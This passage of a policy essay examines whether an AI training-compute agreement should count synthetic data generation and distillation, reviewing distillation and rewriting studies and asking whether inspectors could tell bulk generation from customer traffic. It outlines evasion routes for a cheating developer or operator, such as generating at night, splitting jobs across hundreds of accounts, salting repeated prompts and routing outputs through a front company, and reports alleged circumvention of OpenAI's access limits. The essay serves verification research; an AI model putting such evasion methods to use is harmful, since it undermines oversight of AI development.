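|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 0 | 8.0% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

The last step added only a fifth more examples but raised the AIME score by almost 15 points, so much of that gain must have come from a better recipe. Guha and colleagues found the recipe by running more than a thousand experiments, typically with 31,600 examples each. Collecting up to 16 answers to each question helped. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scores lower on the same tests. None of the many methods they tried for filtering out bad answers significantly improved the student. A developer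 following this recipe would discard few answers, so a rule that counted discarded outputs would add little to the developer's total.

Other experiments show gains from training on more checked answers. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers questions with images, increasing the number of verified answers per question from one to eight raised the average score from 50.5 to 55.2. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) started with about three million chemistry examples and kept 360,000 after checking the answers and traces. As the training set grew from 50,000 to 360,000 examples, the student's score rose from 19.3 to 32.5 and had not levelled off. In both cases the student also trained for longer, which a compute limit would restrict.

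Long reasoning traces also use up a training limit quickly. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. The traces were 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. At equal compute, training on them worked better than training on ordinary answers only on open-ended tasks and for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, a mixture with 25 to 50% reasoning data gave most of the benefit.

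Training on generated data can also produce a worse student than training on the data it replaces. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026) replaced the answers in existing training sets with ones from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the new answers retained 79% of the teacher's quality on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the originals. For a 13-billion-parameter student, the figures were 85% and 99%. Some of the original answers came from distilled datasets, so the experiment partly compared one teacher with another. Replacing answers helps only if the teacher's are better than the ones the developer already has.

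Lambert and Luccioni also measured electricity use. Generating the data took 10.6 kilowatt-hours, while training took 5.35 for the smallest student, which has a billion parameters, and 28.65 for the largest. Generation therefore used between 27% and 66% of the total. Longer answers improved the 7-billion-parameter student, but each extra unit of energy brought a smaller improvement.

By 2026, public post-training datasets were larger than the small corpus. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used about 14 million examples from data that NVIDIA had released, averaging about 7,000 tokens each, or nearly 100 billion tokens in all. A teacher model with 40 billion active parameters could generate that many tokens with 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP if the developer discarded none of the output.

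### Grading the student's own attempts

Unlike the methods above, in which the student imitates text the teacher wrote, on-policy distillation trains the student on its own text. The student attempts a problem, and at each point in the attempt the teacher computes its own probability for each possible next token. The training program then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole attempt.

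*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that distillation often does not save compute compared with a standard form of reinforcement learning. The students had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. By their count, reinforcement learning takes 10 FLOP per student parameter for each token, and distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. On programming problems, reinforcement learning brought one student to 46.4% with 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while distillation from a separate 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after using about 76 times as much. Separate teachers beat reinforcement learning only when mathematics was the sole subject and the student made a single attempt at each problem.

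A copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning worked far better as a teacher. The original student could match the copy's mathematics score with a fiftieth of the compute that reinforcement learning had needed. This saves no compute on a single subject, because the developer must first train the copy. But a developer can train separate specialists in mathematics and programming, then combine them. The combining step added only 5.2% to the compute used for the two specialists, and the whole process took 42% less compute than training one model on both subjects together.

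Several developers now build large models this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek merged separate experts in mathematics, programming, agent work and following instructions into one model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. *MOPD* (2026) applies the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, and reports that the student matched or exceeded its specialist teachers on most tests. In smaller trials where the teacher had a different origin from the student, training became unstable, and one run collapsed after about 18 steps.

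This is mildly reassuring for an agreement, because the best teacher models for this method come from recent reinforcement learning, which a training limit should already cover. A permitted model from another company would often be a poor substitute. Ordinary files of reasoning traces are harder to control, because student models learn well from them even when another company's model produced them.

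### What a better teacher is worth

Researchers at Apple have tried to predict how good a student will be before anyone trains it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students did not read generated text. They read ordinary web text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Busbridge and colleagues measured the result by loss, where lower is better, and fitted this formula:

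- L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%.

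The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more data, which brings its loss closer to the teacher's. The middle part grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate, and this widens the gap between their losses. Past a certain point, the gap widens by more than the teacher's loss falls, so the student ends up worse. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

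If a developer must train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gives a better student than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation gives a better student if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the student's training stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough compute or data, ordinary training does as well.

An agreement that froze training but allowed inference would create almost exactly the conditions that favour distillation. Good teachers would already exist, customers would be paying for them, and the limit would keep each student's training small. Running the teacher could also take a large share of the compute. Busbridge and colleagues find that when the student has fewer than 3 billion parameters and the total compute is at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the best split is about equal between training the student and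 running the teacher, with much less for training the teacher.

The formula does not cover cases where a provider sells only text and so does not give customers all of its model's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues also did not test reasoning traces or the selection of good outputs, where extra generation might help most.

### Synthetic text for pre-training

Pre-training needs far more text, and developers usually get it by having a model rewrite web pages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated over eight trillion tokens for Trinity Large's training data, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, and calls this one of the largest publicly documented efforts of its kind. The large corpus of ten trillion tokens is therefore close to what one company has already produced.

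The most careful comparison is *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Hugging Face. The researchers trained a series of models on 21 billion tokens each, normally half original web text and half rewritten text, and averaged each model's scores over 12 tests. A 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 11.82 points when trained on web text of high educational quality, and 15.31 when half of that text was replaced with mathematics problems based on the same kind of pages. Training on DCLM, the best existing web dataset they tested, gave 13.77.

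They then changed the size of the model that did the rewriting and kept the student's training the same:

| Student's parameters | Rewriter: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

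A rewriter with 1 billion parameters was clearly better than one with 270 million. Larger rewriters scored about the same as the one with 1 billion, even though the largest needed 27 times as much compute. A harder rewriting task benefited from 4 billion parameters, though. The style of rewriting mattered more than the rewriter's size, and tables and mathematics problems gave the best scores.

If this holds for larger students, rewriting takes so little compute that counting it would hardly matter. A 1.7-billion-parameter model, the size Niklaus and colleagues chose for their final dataset, could write ten trillion tokens with 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the compute needed to train the large student. The 40-billion-parameter teacher assumed earlier would use over 20 times as much, perhaps for no benefit.

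The best mixtures contained 60 to 80% synthetic text. With none of the original text, scores fell for all four new styles, though only slightly for mathematics problems. The student models did worse mainly on everyday common sense and language. According to Niklaus and colleagues, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) similarly concluded that synthetic text alone may not beat natural text, but a mixture can speed up learning.

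*It's All Training* (2026) makes a stronger case for purely synthetic text. Its dataset, SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. At equal training compute, a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than models trained on two ordinary datasets, and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended tests. But when Niklaus and colleagues tested SYNTH, it scored only 10.03, well behind DCLM. They trained their models for a much shorter time, compared SYNTH with different web text and used a different test format. SYNTH contains many questions and instructions, which probably helps on tests that look similar. Models trained on it did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge.

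The same problem makes some company results hard to interpret. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that synthetic questions and answers raised a model's score on GPQA from 30.8 to 41.9 in a trial with 100 billion training tokens. The score on another broad test, MMLU-Pro, rose by less than two points, and mathematics scores hardly changed. NVIDIA had based the questions on the training portions of public benchmarks, so some of the GPQA gain may come from familiarity with that style of question.

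Rewriting is also useful when good text runs out. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, gave a 300-million-parameter model only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited training. The model's best loss was 3.55 with that text alone. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, and more versions seemed unlikely to help much. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting generated explanations between them worked better. It was equivalent to having 1.8 times as much real text, and the gains showed less sign of levelling off.

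### Model collapse

One argument for ignoring generated data is that models trained on it eventually deteriorate, an effect researchers call model collapse. If a developer trains a model on another model's output, uses the new model to generate the next training set, and repeats the process, errors accumulate and unusual facts and phrases disappear.

Model collapse is a weak safeguard for an agreement because it builds up over repeated rounds of training, which a working limit on training would stop. A developer with a large corpus from one permitted model needs only a single round and can mix in real text. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested mixtures with up to 50% synthetic data on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models tolerated about twice the synthetic share of smaller ones for the same loss of quality, even though the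 experiment deliberately omitted the filtering a real developer would use.

Repetition can still make the data from a single round of generation less useful. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to write mathematics problems and found that 7,619 of 10,000 outputs from Qwen 3 began with the same word. SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably, and only 68% of a sample of its outputs had complete solutions, but models trained on its more varied text performed better. A developer may therefore generate extra text to get variety as well as correctness.

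### When a student beats its teacher

The evidence up to 2025 mostly suggests that student models approach their teachers' performance but do not surpass it. On AIME, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored about seven points below R1, and the s1 model scored about three points below Gemini.

Student models sometimes outperform their teachers. The Apple formula always puts the student's loss above the teacher's, but the student did better in some of the experiments the formula is based on. Liu and colleagues found a bigger difference when they improved a copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and used the copy to teach the original. The teacher scored 40% in mathematics and the student scored 51%, which Liu and colleagues could not explain. Merged models exceed their teachers because one student can combine the skills of several specialists.

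A student can also surpass its teacher if the developer trains it on only the teacher's best work. Suppose the teacher solves a problem once in every 50 attempts on average. In 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of producing at least one correct trace. A student trained on such traces may then solve similar problems much more often than once in 50. The extra information comes from the answer key or the program that checks the work. Problems that the teacher never solves contribute nothing.

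Sometimes the developer does not need an answer key. Guo and colleagues report that the early version of R1 that scored 77.9% on AIME reached 86.7% when software took the most common of several answers. A student model that learned to give those answers in one attempt would do better than its teacher does in a single attempt.

Selection may matter less when the teacher is much stronger than the student. Only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 training set were correct, and the model still improved greatly. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), on-policy distillation from a well-trained teacher helped a student even when the teacher failed every problem used in training. These results and the failure of filters in OpenThoughts suggest that students learn general reasoning habits from a stronger model, whether or not each answer is right. A developer who already has the strongest permitted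 model cannot learn better habits from another model, so they would depend more on checking answers.

### Repeated rounds

A developer can repeat the cycle, using each improved model to generate the next batch. Guo and colleagues published scores after each stage of R1's training. DeepSeek first trained on a small set of examples, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It then generated answers, kept the good ones and trained on them along with other data. The final stage was more reinforcement learning.

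| | First examples | Reinforcement learning | Generate, filter and train | More reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

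On the mathematics, science and LiveCodeBench tests, most of the improvement came from the first stage of reinforcement learning. Filtering and retraining added about four points on AIME and one on LiveCodeBench, and the last stage added less than two on each. Guo and colleagues attribute the small final gains to the extensive reasoning training already done. The Codeforces rating kept rising, however, and general helpfulness improved most in the last stage.

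R1 is only one model, and its developer changed the data and methods between stages. Still, its results show no sign of the long, steady improvement that AlphaGo Zero made over more than a thousand rounds. The single round of data that a training limit would still allow raised R1's mathematics scores by a few points.

### Gain per unit of generation compute

A few papers report enough detail to estimate how much capability each unit of generation compute added. The table uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated and leaves out the compute used to read prompts and source documents. Google has not published the size of its Gemini model, so the s1 row assumes 40 billion active parameters. It also assumes that the discarded traces were as long as the kept ones. The OpenThoughts row assumes 7,000 tokens per example, about the average in LIMO, a smaller dataset written partly by the same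 teacher model.

| Experiment | Tokens written | Generation compute (FLOP) | Gain | Gain per 10¹⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, all 59,029 traces | 0.3 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 23 points on AIME | 10 points |
| OpenThoughts3 | 8.4 billion | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 31 points over 12 tests | 0.6 points |
| Niklaus and colleagues, 1-billion rewriter | 10.5 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 points over 12 tests | 1.7 points |
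| Niklaus and colleagues, 27-billion rewriter | 10.5 billion | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 points over 12 tests | 0.05 points |
| Kim and colleagues, 32 rewrites | 3.7 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14 lower loss | 0.02 |
| Kim and colleagues, 32 explanations | 2.2 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.21 lower loss | 0.06 |

The tests differ, so the last column is most useful for comparing rows from the same experiment. In the two rows for Niklaus and colleagues, a bigger rewriter improves the result very little. The compute figures can be compared across all rows, and all of them are small. Sixteen H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, could write the OpenThoughts3 dataset in about four days. Generating the data and training the student on it five times would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a quarter of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, so adding generation to the total would not bring this project under supervision.

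These student models are small and far behind the best models of 2026, so their results do not show what similar data would do for a frontier model. The figures for larger projects are incomplete. Guo and colleagues do not say how many outputs DeepSeek discarded to get its 800,000 examples. The Arcee report does not compare its model with one trained without the eight trillion tokens, and the Nemotron result is reported without the compute used to write the questions.

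### An experiment for negotiators

Niklaus and colleagues come closest to providing the evidence negotiators need, because they kept training the same and varied the compute used for generation. But they varied it by changing the size of the rewriting model, whereas the main worry for an agreement is that a developer will have a strong permitted model write many answers and keep only the best. Guha and colleagues tested filters with training sets of a fixed size, but their teacher models were much stronger than the student, and they did not study what happens when a developer keeps one answer in a hundred.

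The small corpus would suit such a test. A researcher would train three 32-billion-parameter students, each on ten billion tokens using 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 40-billion-parameter teacher would write 100 answers for every one needed. One student would train on an answer picked at random from each hundred, another on the best of ten, and the third on the best of all 100. The three could share the same pool of answers, so the experiment would take about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the price per FLOP that Erben and colleagues cite, it would cost about $60,000. The researcher should run it once on problems with checkable answers and once on work such as essays, where another model has to judge quality.

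If all three students did equally well on new problems, there would be little reason to count discarded outputs. If the best-of-100 student did better, the researcher could work out how much extra training would have given the same improvement. Suppose a student trained on random answers needed three times the training compute to match it. Then 7.9 × 10²² FLOP of extra generation would have replaced 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP of training, or about 20 FLOP of generation per FLOP of training. Negotiators could then count generation at a twentieth of its compute, rather than in full or not at all.

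A fourth student should be a copy of the teacher, trained on the best of its own answers. If this student clearly beat the teacher on new problems, a developer could use permitted inference and a small training run to build a better model than the agreement allows. Leaving generation out of the count would then be hard to defend.

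## Whether bulk generation can be told from customer service

If an agreement restricted generated data, inspectors would have to find the machines producing it. Interactive serving means answering requests from users or their software as they arrive, while bulk generation means producing many outputs with nobody waiting for them. The chips do the same arithmetic in both cases, so inspectors would have to look at when requests arrive, how much power the chips draw and what the prompts contain. The two kinds of work make different demands on a data centre, but many honest customers also send work in bulk.

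### What a waiting user requires

When a student asks a chatbot for homework help, the server must start answering soon and then produce text at a steady pace. Engineers therefore limit both the time to the first token and the time between tokens. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes limits at Microsoft of between a second and a minute for the first token, which the service might have to meet for 95% of requests. Batch jobs have only a deadline, such as 24 hours to summarise a company's documents.

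A chip can process many requests together in a batch. To generate each token, it reads the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. A bigger batch gets more tokens from the same chip, but each user waits longer for the next one. A provider with waiting users therefore has to limit the batch, while a bulk job can use a batch as large as the chip's memory allows.

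Serving users who are waiting for replies also requires spare chips. According to *Echo* (2025), providers often install more capacity than they usually need to handle sudden bursts, which leaves expensive hardware underused. A bulk job can wait in a queue, so it needs no reserve and can keep the chips busy day and night.

### Daily cycles and power

Records of real traffic show some of these differences. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) reports that interactive requests usually arrive one or a few at a time, while batch requests arrive by the thousand or even the million. In a week of Microsoft traffic from November 2024, Jaiswal and colleagues found that interactive requests rose and fell with the time of day, while batch requests stayed fairly steady. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) published records of 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform from the year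 to April 2026. Traffic on that platform also peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings and fell overnight.

An inspector might therefore look for data centres that stay busy at night. A power meter would be the least intrusive way to check, but measurements from a working data centre suggest it would work poorly. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two weeks of Ant Group data from an AI agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but power fell only to 80%. GPU utilisation, which usually measures whether a chip is busy rather than how much useful work it does, fell from 74.8% to 61.4%. An inspector watching the meter would hardly have noticed that most of the requests had stopped, and could easily miss a bulk job that replaced them.

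An operator could generate a lot of training data at night, when demand is low, without customers noticing. Suppose ten thousand chips are fully occupied by day, and demand drops to 17.6% of that level for ten hours each night. At the speed assumed earlier, a 40-billion-parameter teacher running on the idle capacity could write the small corpus of ten billion tokens in about 16 minutes, and the large corpus of ten trillion in 27 nights.

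An honest provider has good reason to fill those hours too. Jaiswal and colleagues designed a system that holds batch requests in a queue and releases them when interactive use of a server's memory drops below 60%. A request that has waited more than ten hours gets the same priority as an interactive one. In simulations, the whole system saved up to 25% of GPU-hours. A steady load may therefore show only that a provider manages its chips well.

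Batch size is not a much better sign of bulk generation, although inspectors might get it without extra record-keeping, because exact replay already requires operators to record it. Busy interactive services also use large batches. In two clusters that served coding agents for the Chinese company Alibaba, each running copy of the model received more than 40 requests per minute on average (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *SMetric*).

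What people ask about also follows a daily cycle. Anthropic (2026) reports in its June *Economic Index* that Claude users ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. Traffic that a developer invented to disguise a data pipeline might lack such patterns. But if bulk generation made up 2% of traffic and covered the same subjects at all hours, it would only lower the recipe peak from 2.3 to about 2.27. This check could expose a data centre with hardly any real customers, but not a small job hidden among millions of them.

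### Signs in the requests

The requests contain better evidence, but collecting it intrudes more on customers. A power meter records none of it, and a bandwidth monitor, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, measures only the amount and rate of traffic. The table assumes a network tap that keeps only times, sizes and hashes, with a label for each account. The operator's logs also contain the text.

| Sign of bulk generation | Power meter | Network tap | Operator's logs | What inspectors learn about customers |
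|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts built from a template | No | Only if their lengths are unusually regular | Yes | What customers ask and how their software works |
| Many samples of one prompt | No | Yes, if the text is identical | Yes | Which requests match, or the text itself |
| Automatic scoring | No | Sometimes, if a model does the scoring | Partly | How customers test their work |
| No follow-up | No | Yes, from sizes and accounts | Yes | When and how much each customer uses the service |
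| Outputs stay on the operator's network | No | Yes, if taps cover internal and external cables | Yes | Who receives the outputs |

Templates are a weak sign of bulk generation because ordinary software routinely uses them. Agents built with the same framework begin with the same instructions, and Wang and colleagues found that these instructions made up 18 to 20% of the text the servers could reuse from earlier requests.

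Repeated prompts are more suspicious. A developer who wants the best of 100 answers sends the same question 100 times, and each copy produces the same hash. The tap can reveal the repetition without revealing the question, although a verifier who guessed the question could hash the guess and look for a match. The developer could easily hide the repetition by adding a different random word to each prompt. Honest users also repeat prompts, for example to test a model's reliability or to take the most common of several answers.

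Automatic scoring often leaves no trace on the AI chips, because an ordinary processor can do it. If another model does the grading, the tap may record a request slightly longer than an answer just generated. But coding agents also check their own work frequently. Of the tool calls that Zheng and colleagues recorded, 52.2% ran commands, a category that includes running tests.

Follow-up messages are easier to detect without reading any text. Chatbots and agents usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so each request is longer than the previous request and its answer combined. Nixon and colleagues used this to reconstruct conversations from account labels, models and token counts alone. A pipeline that asked millions of separate questions would not show this growth, but neither do many legitimate requests. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*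 (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) found that the median session with one of Microsoft's workplace assistants contained a single call to the model.

The ratio of input to output may be a more useful sign. The median request in Zheng and colleagues' data had about 70,000 tokens of input and 188 of output, because agents keep rereading long files and histories. A pipeline that writes reasoning traces instead turns a short question into perhaps 5,000 tokens. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, input exceeded output about fourteenfold over the year, so an account with far more output than input would stand out. But difficult questions to reasoning models also produce long answers. A developer who rewrites web pages has inputs and outputs of similar length, and one who records agents at work for later training has the same long inputs as any other agent user.

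Outputs that never leave the operator's network are not strong evidence of bulk generation, because operators also use AI internally for other purposes, such as Google's developer tools. A developer could also set up a company outside the data centre to buy the outputs and pass them back. To someone monitoring a network tap, this would look like a sale to a customer.

None of these signs would reveal a provider that trains on old customer conversations, since that traffic was genuine.

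### Honest work that looks the same

The strongest evidence against detection is that providers openly sell bulk generation. *DeServe* (2025) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI offered half-price processing to customers willing to wait up to 24 hours. One of the paper's examples of offline work, generating responses for a large dataset, is also the first step in distillation. Other companies use batch jobs to label data, run simulations or judge the tone of thousands of stored documents.

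The discount can also be used to roughly estimate the cost of disguising a bulk job. A developer could send the same prompts through the ordinary service, at a pace that followed the working day, for about twice the price, which would be a modest expense for avoiding an inspection.

Batch work was already common before agents became widespread. Jaiswal and colleagues give daily totals of about 1.4 million interactive requests and 0.2 to 0.4 million batch requests, so batch work made up 12 to 22% of the total. Those figures are from 2024, count requests rather than tokens and cover only four models in the United States. The figures for 2026 mostly concern agents:

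| Service | Period | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Deep Research (Arya and colleagues) | June 2026 | Model calls with no new human input | 89.3% |
| Microsoft Enterprise Chat (Arya and colleagues) | July 2026 | Model calls with no new human input | 59.9% |
| Claude Code and Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | September 2025 to June 2026 | Steps that followed a tool's result | 89% |
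| Ant Group's agent platform (Zheng and colleagues) | Two weeks in 2026 | Tasks started by automation | 35.8% |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent (*AgentLogs*) | May 2025 to September 2026 | Sessions started by a failed workflow, an alert or a rare trigger such as a schedule | 2.3% |

The third row comes from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers. The last row comes from *AgentLogs* (2026), which covers software agents that work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

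The table shows two kinds of automation. Most calls to a research or coding agent have no new human message behind them, but somebody usually asked for the task and may be waiting for the result. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a sample of 761 million model calls by GitHub Copilot, in which a few user messages set off long chains of calls that the agent made on its own. Wang and colleagues note that such agents still need quick answers, because they may treat a slow response as a failure.

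Tasks that software starts by itself look more like bulk generation. On Ant Group's platform, they were spread fairly evenly over the day, and most recurring ones ran at least every half hour. The low figure for GitHub suggests that such tasks are still rare in some services, so an inspector could not use one rate for every provider.

An agent usually waits for one answer before it sends the next request, while a simple pipeline can send thousands at once. Among pairs of requests that branched from the same earlier request, Zheng and colleagues found that only 0.225% overlapped in time. An inspector could therefore look for accounts with many simultaneous requests that don't belong to any conversation. This should catch a careless developer, but not one who ran a thousand coding agents overnight and kept their work for training, because a software company might run the same agents to fix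 its own programs.

Ordinary traffic also changes quickly. Over the year that Nixon and colleagues studied, the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. Users sent their next request sooner, and fewer had answers streamed word by word. A detector fitted to traffic from the start of that year might have mistaken many ordinary users for pipelines by the end.

### What false alarms would mean

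A detector can be right about most jobs and still be wrong about most of the jobs it flags. Suppose b is the share of jobs that are hidden generation, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest jobs that it flags by mistake. Then:

- share of alarms that are correct = bt ÷ [bt + (1 − b)f]

The table applies this to a million jobs of equal size, with a detector that catches 90% of hidden generation.

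| Hidden share of jobs | Honest jobs flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

If hidden generation were 2% of traffic, a detector that wrongly flagged one honest job in twenty would flag almost three honest jobs for every hidden generation job it caught. For 95% of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one honest job in a thousand.

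For a big provider, assuming 2% is generous to the detector. Alibaba's main serving software handles hundreds of trillions of tokens a day, according to *RTP-LLM* (2026). If the total were 200 trillion, 2% would be four trillion a day, enough to generate the large corpus in two and a half days. A developer could instead spread that corpus over a year and use only about 0.01% of the traffic. At that share, eleven out of twelve flags from the best detector in the table would be wrong.

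These calculations also treat false alarms as random, when they would mostly fall on honest customers with bulk work. A detector might identify bulk jobs perfectly but give no information about what the outputs were for. If honest batch work made up 12 to 22% of traffic, as at Microsoft in 2024, and hidden generation another 2%, only 8 to 14% of that detector's alarms would be correct. Repeating the test would not help, because a company that summarises its documents every night would set off the alarm every night.

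Inspectors could instead investigate the biggest accounts by hand. *ServeGen* (2025) found that 29 of the 2,412 clients in one set of records sent 90% of the requests. At most 50 accounts can each have 2% or more of a provider's traffic, so inspectors could ask each account holder what the work was for. A developer could respond by splitting the job across many accounts. The other 2,383 clients averaged about 0.004% of requests each, so a job making up 2% of requests would need about 480 accounts to look ordinary. That would increase the number of clients by a fifth, which inspectors might notice if they could check that customers were real. Companies already compare accounts this way to look for distillation on their own services, but under an agreement the operator, which controls the account records, could be the one cheating.

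A detector based on timing and volume might help in choosing which accounts to examine, but an alarm would be poor evidence of a violation. An agreement would also have to provide access to some text and customer records, or set a rule that applied regardless of the work's purpose.

### A trial with known answers

The public records cannot show how accurate such a detector would be. Nixon and colleagues released times, anonymous accounts and token counts, but no prompts. Zhu and colleagues removed the text from their records to protect privacy. Neither dataset includes power readings or records whether anyone later trained a model on the outputs. A useful dataset would need all of this information for the same machines.

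A provider could create a labelled test set by hiding known bulk-generation jobs in its own customer traffic. Scher and Thiergart point out that temporary access to code would give inspectors correctly labelled examples for recognising training, and the same should work for generation. The trial could run for a week on a thousand chips serving real customers. If the hidden jobs made up 2% of the chips' output, they would produce about 15 billion tokens at the speed assumed earlier, somewhat more than the small corpus.

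One team would generate training data in three ways: without disguise, spread over many accounts in step with customer demand, and as agents doing realistic work. A second team would try to find this data generation without knowing which jobs were which. The traffic should also include at least 3,000 legitimate batch jobs, evaluations and overnight agent tasks. If the detector flagged none of them, the provider could be 95% confident that the detector would flag fewer than about one in a thousand similar jobs.

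The second team should first use only the power readings, then add the tap records, and finally the operator's logs. Comparing the three results would show negotiators how much accuracy they would gain each time customers gave up more privacy. The agent jobs would be the hardest to find. If the team could not find them even with the full logs, inspectors would be unlikely to find them in a data centre whose operator was trying to deceive the inspectors.

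## What the commercial distillation disputes show about detection

AI companies already search their own traffic for bulk generation, because some competitors train on their models' answers. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. These disputes are the nearest thing to a field test of detection, but they involve providers trying to detect misuse by customers, whereas treaty inspectors might have to detect violations by the providers themselves.

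AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is common around the world and not illegal in itself. The American companies object because their terms restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. Anthropic also does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had already noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through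 OpenAI's API. If that data helped train R1, noticing the activity was not enough to prevent the distillation.

In a February 2026 memorandum to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI said DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect outputs from American models automatically and had got round OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI also complained that Chinese firms were trying to "free-ride" on American technology (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that most of the suspicious activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

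The passages that Just Security quotes describe what DeepSeek's staff did, but not how much text they collected or which models were trained on it. Guo and colleagues say in their R1 paper that DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs late in pre-training, but that some web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

### Anthropic's first report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is a request and the model's answer.

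| Company | Exchanges | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
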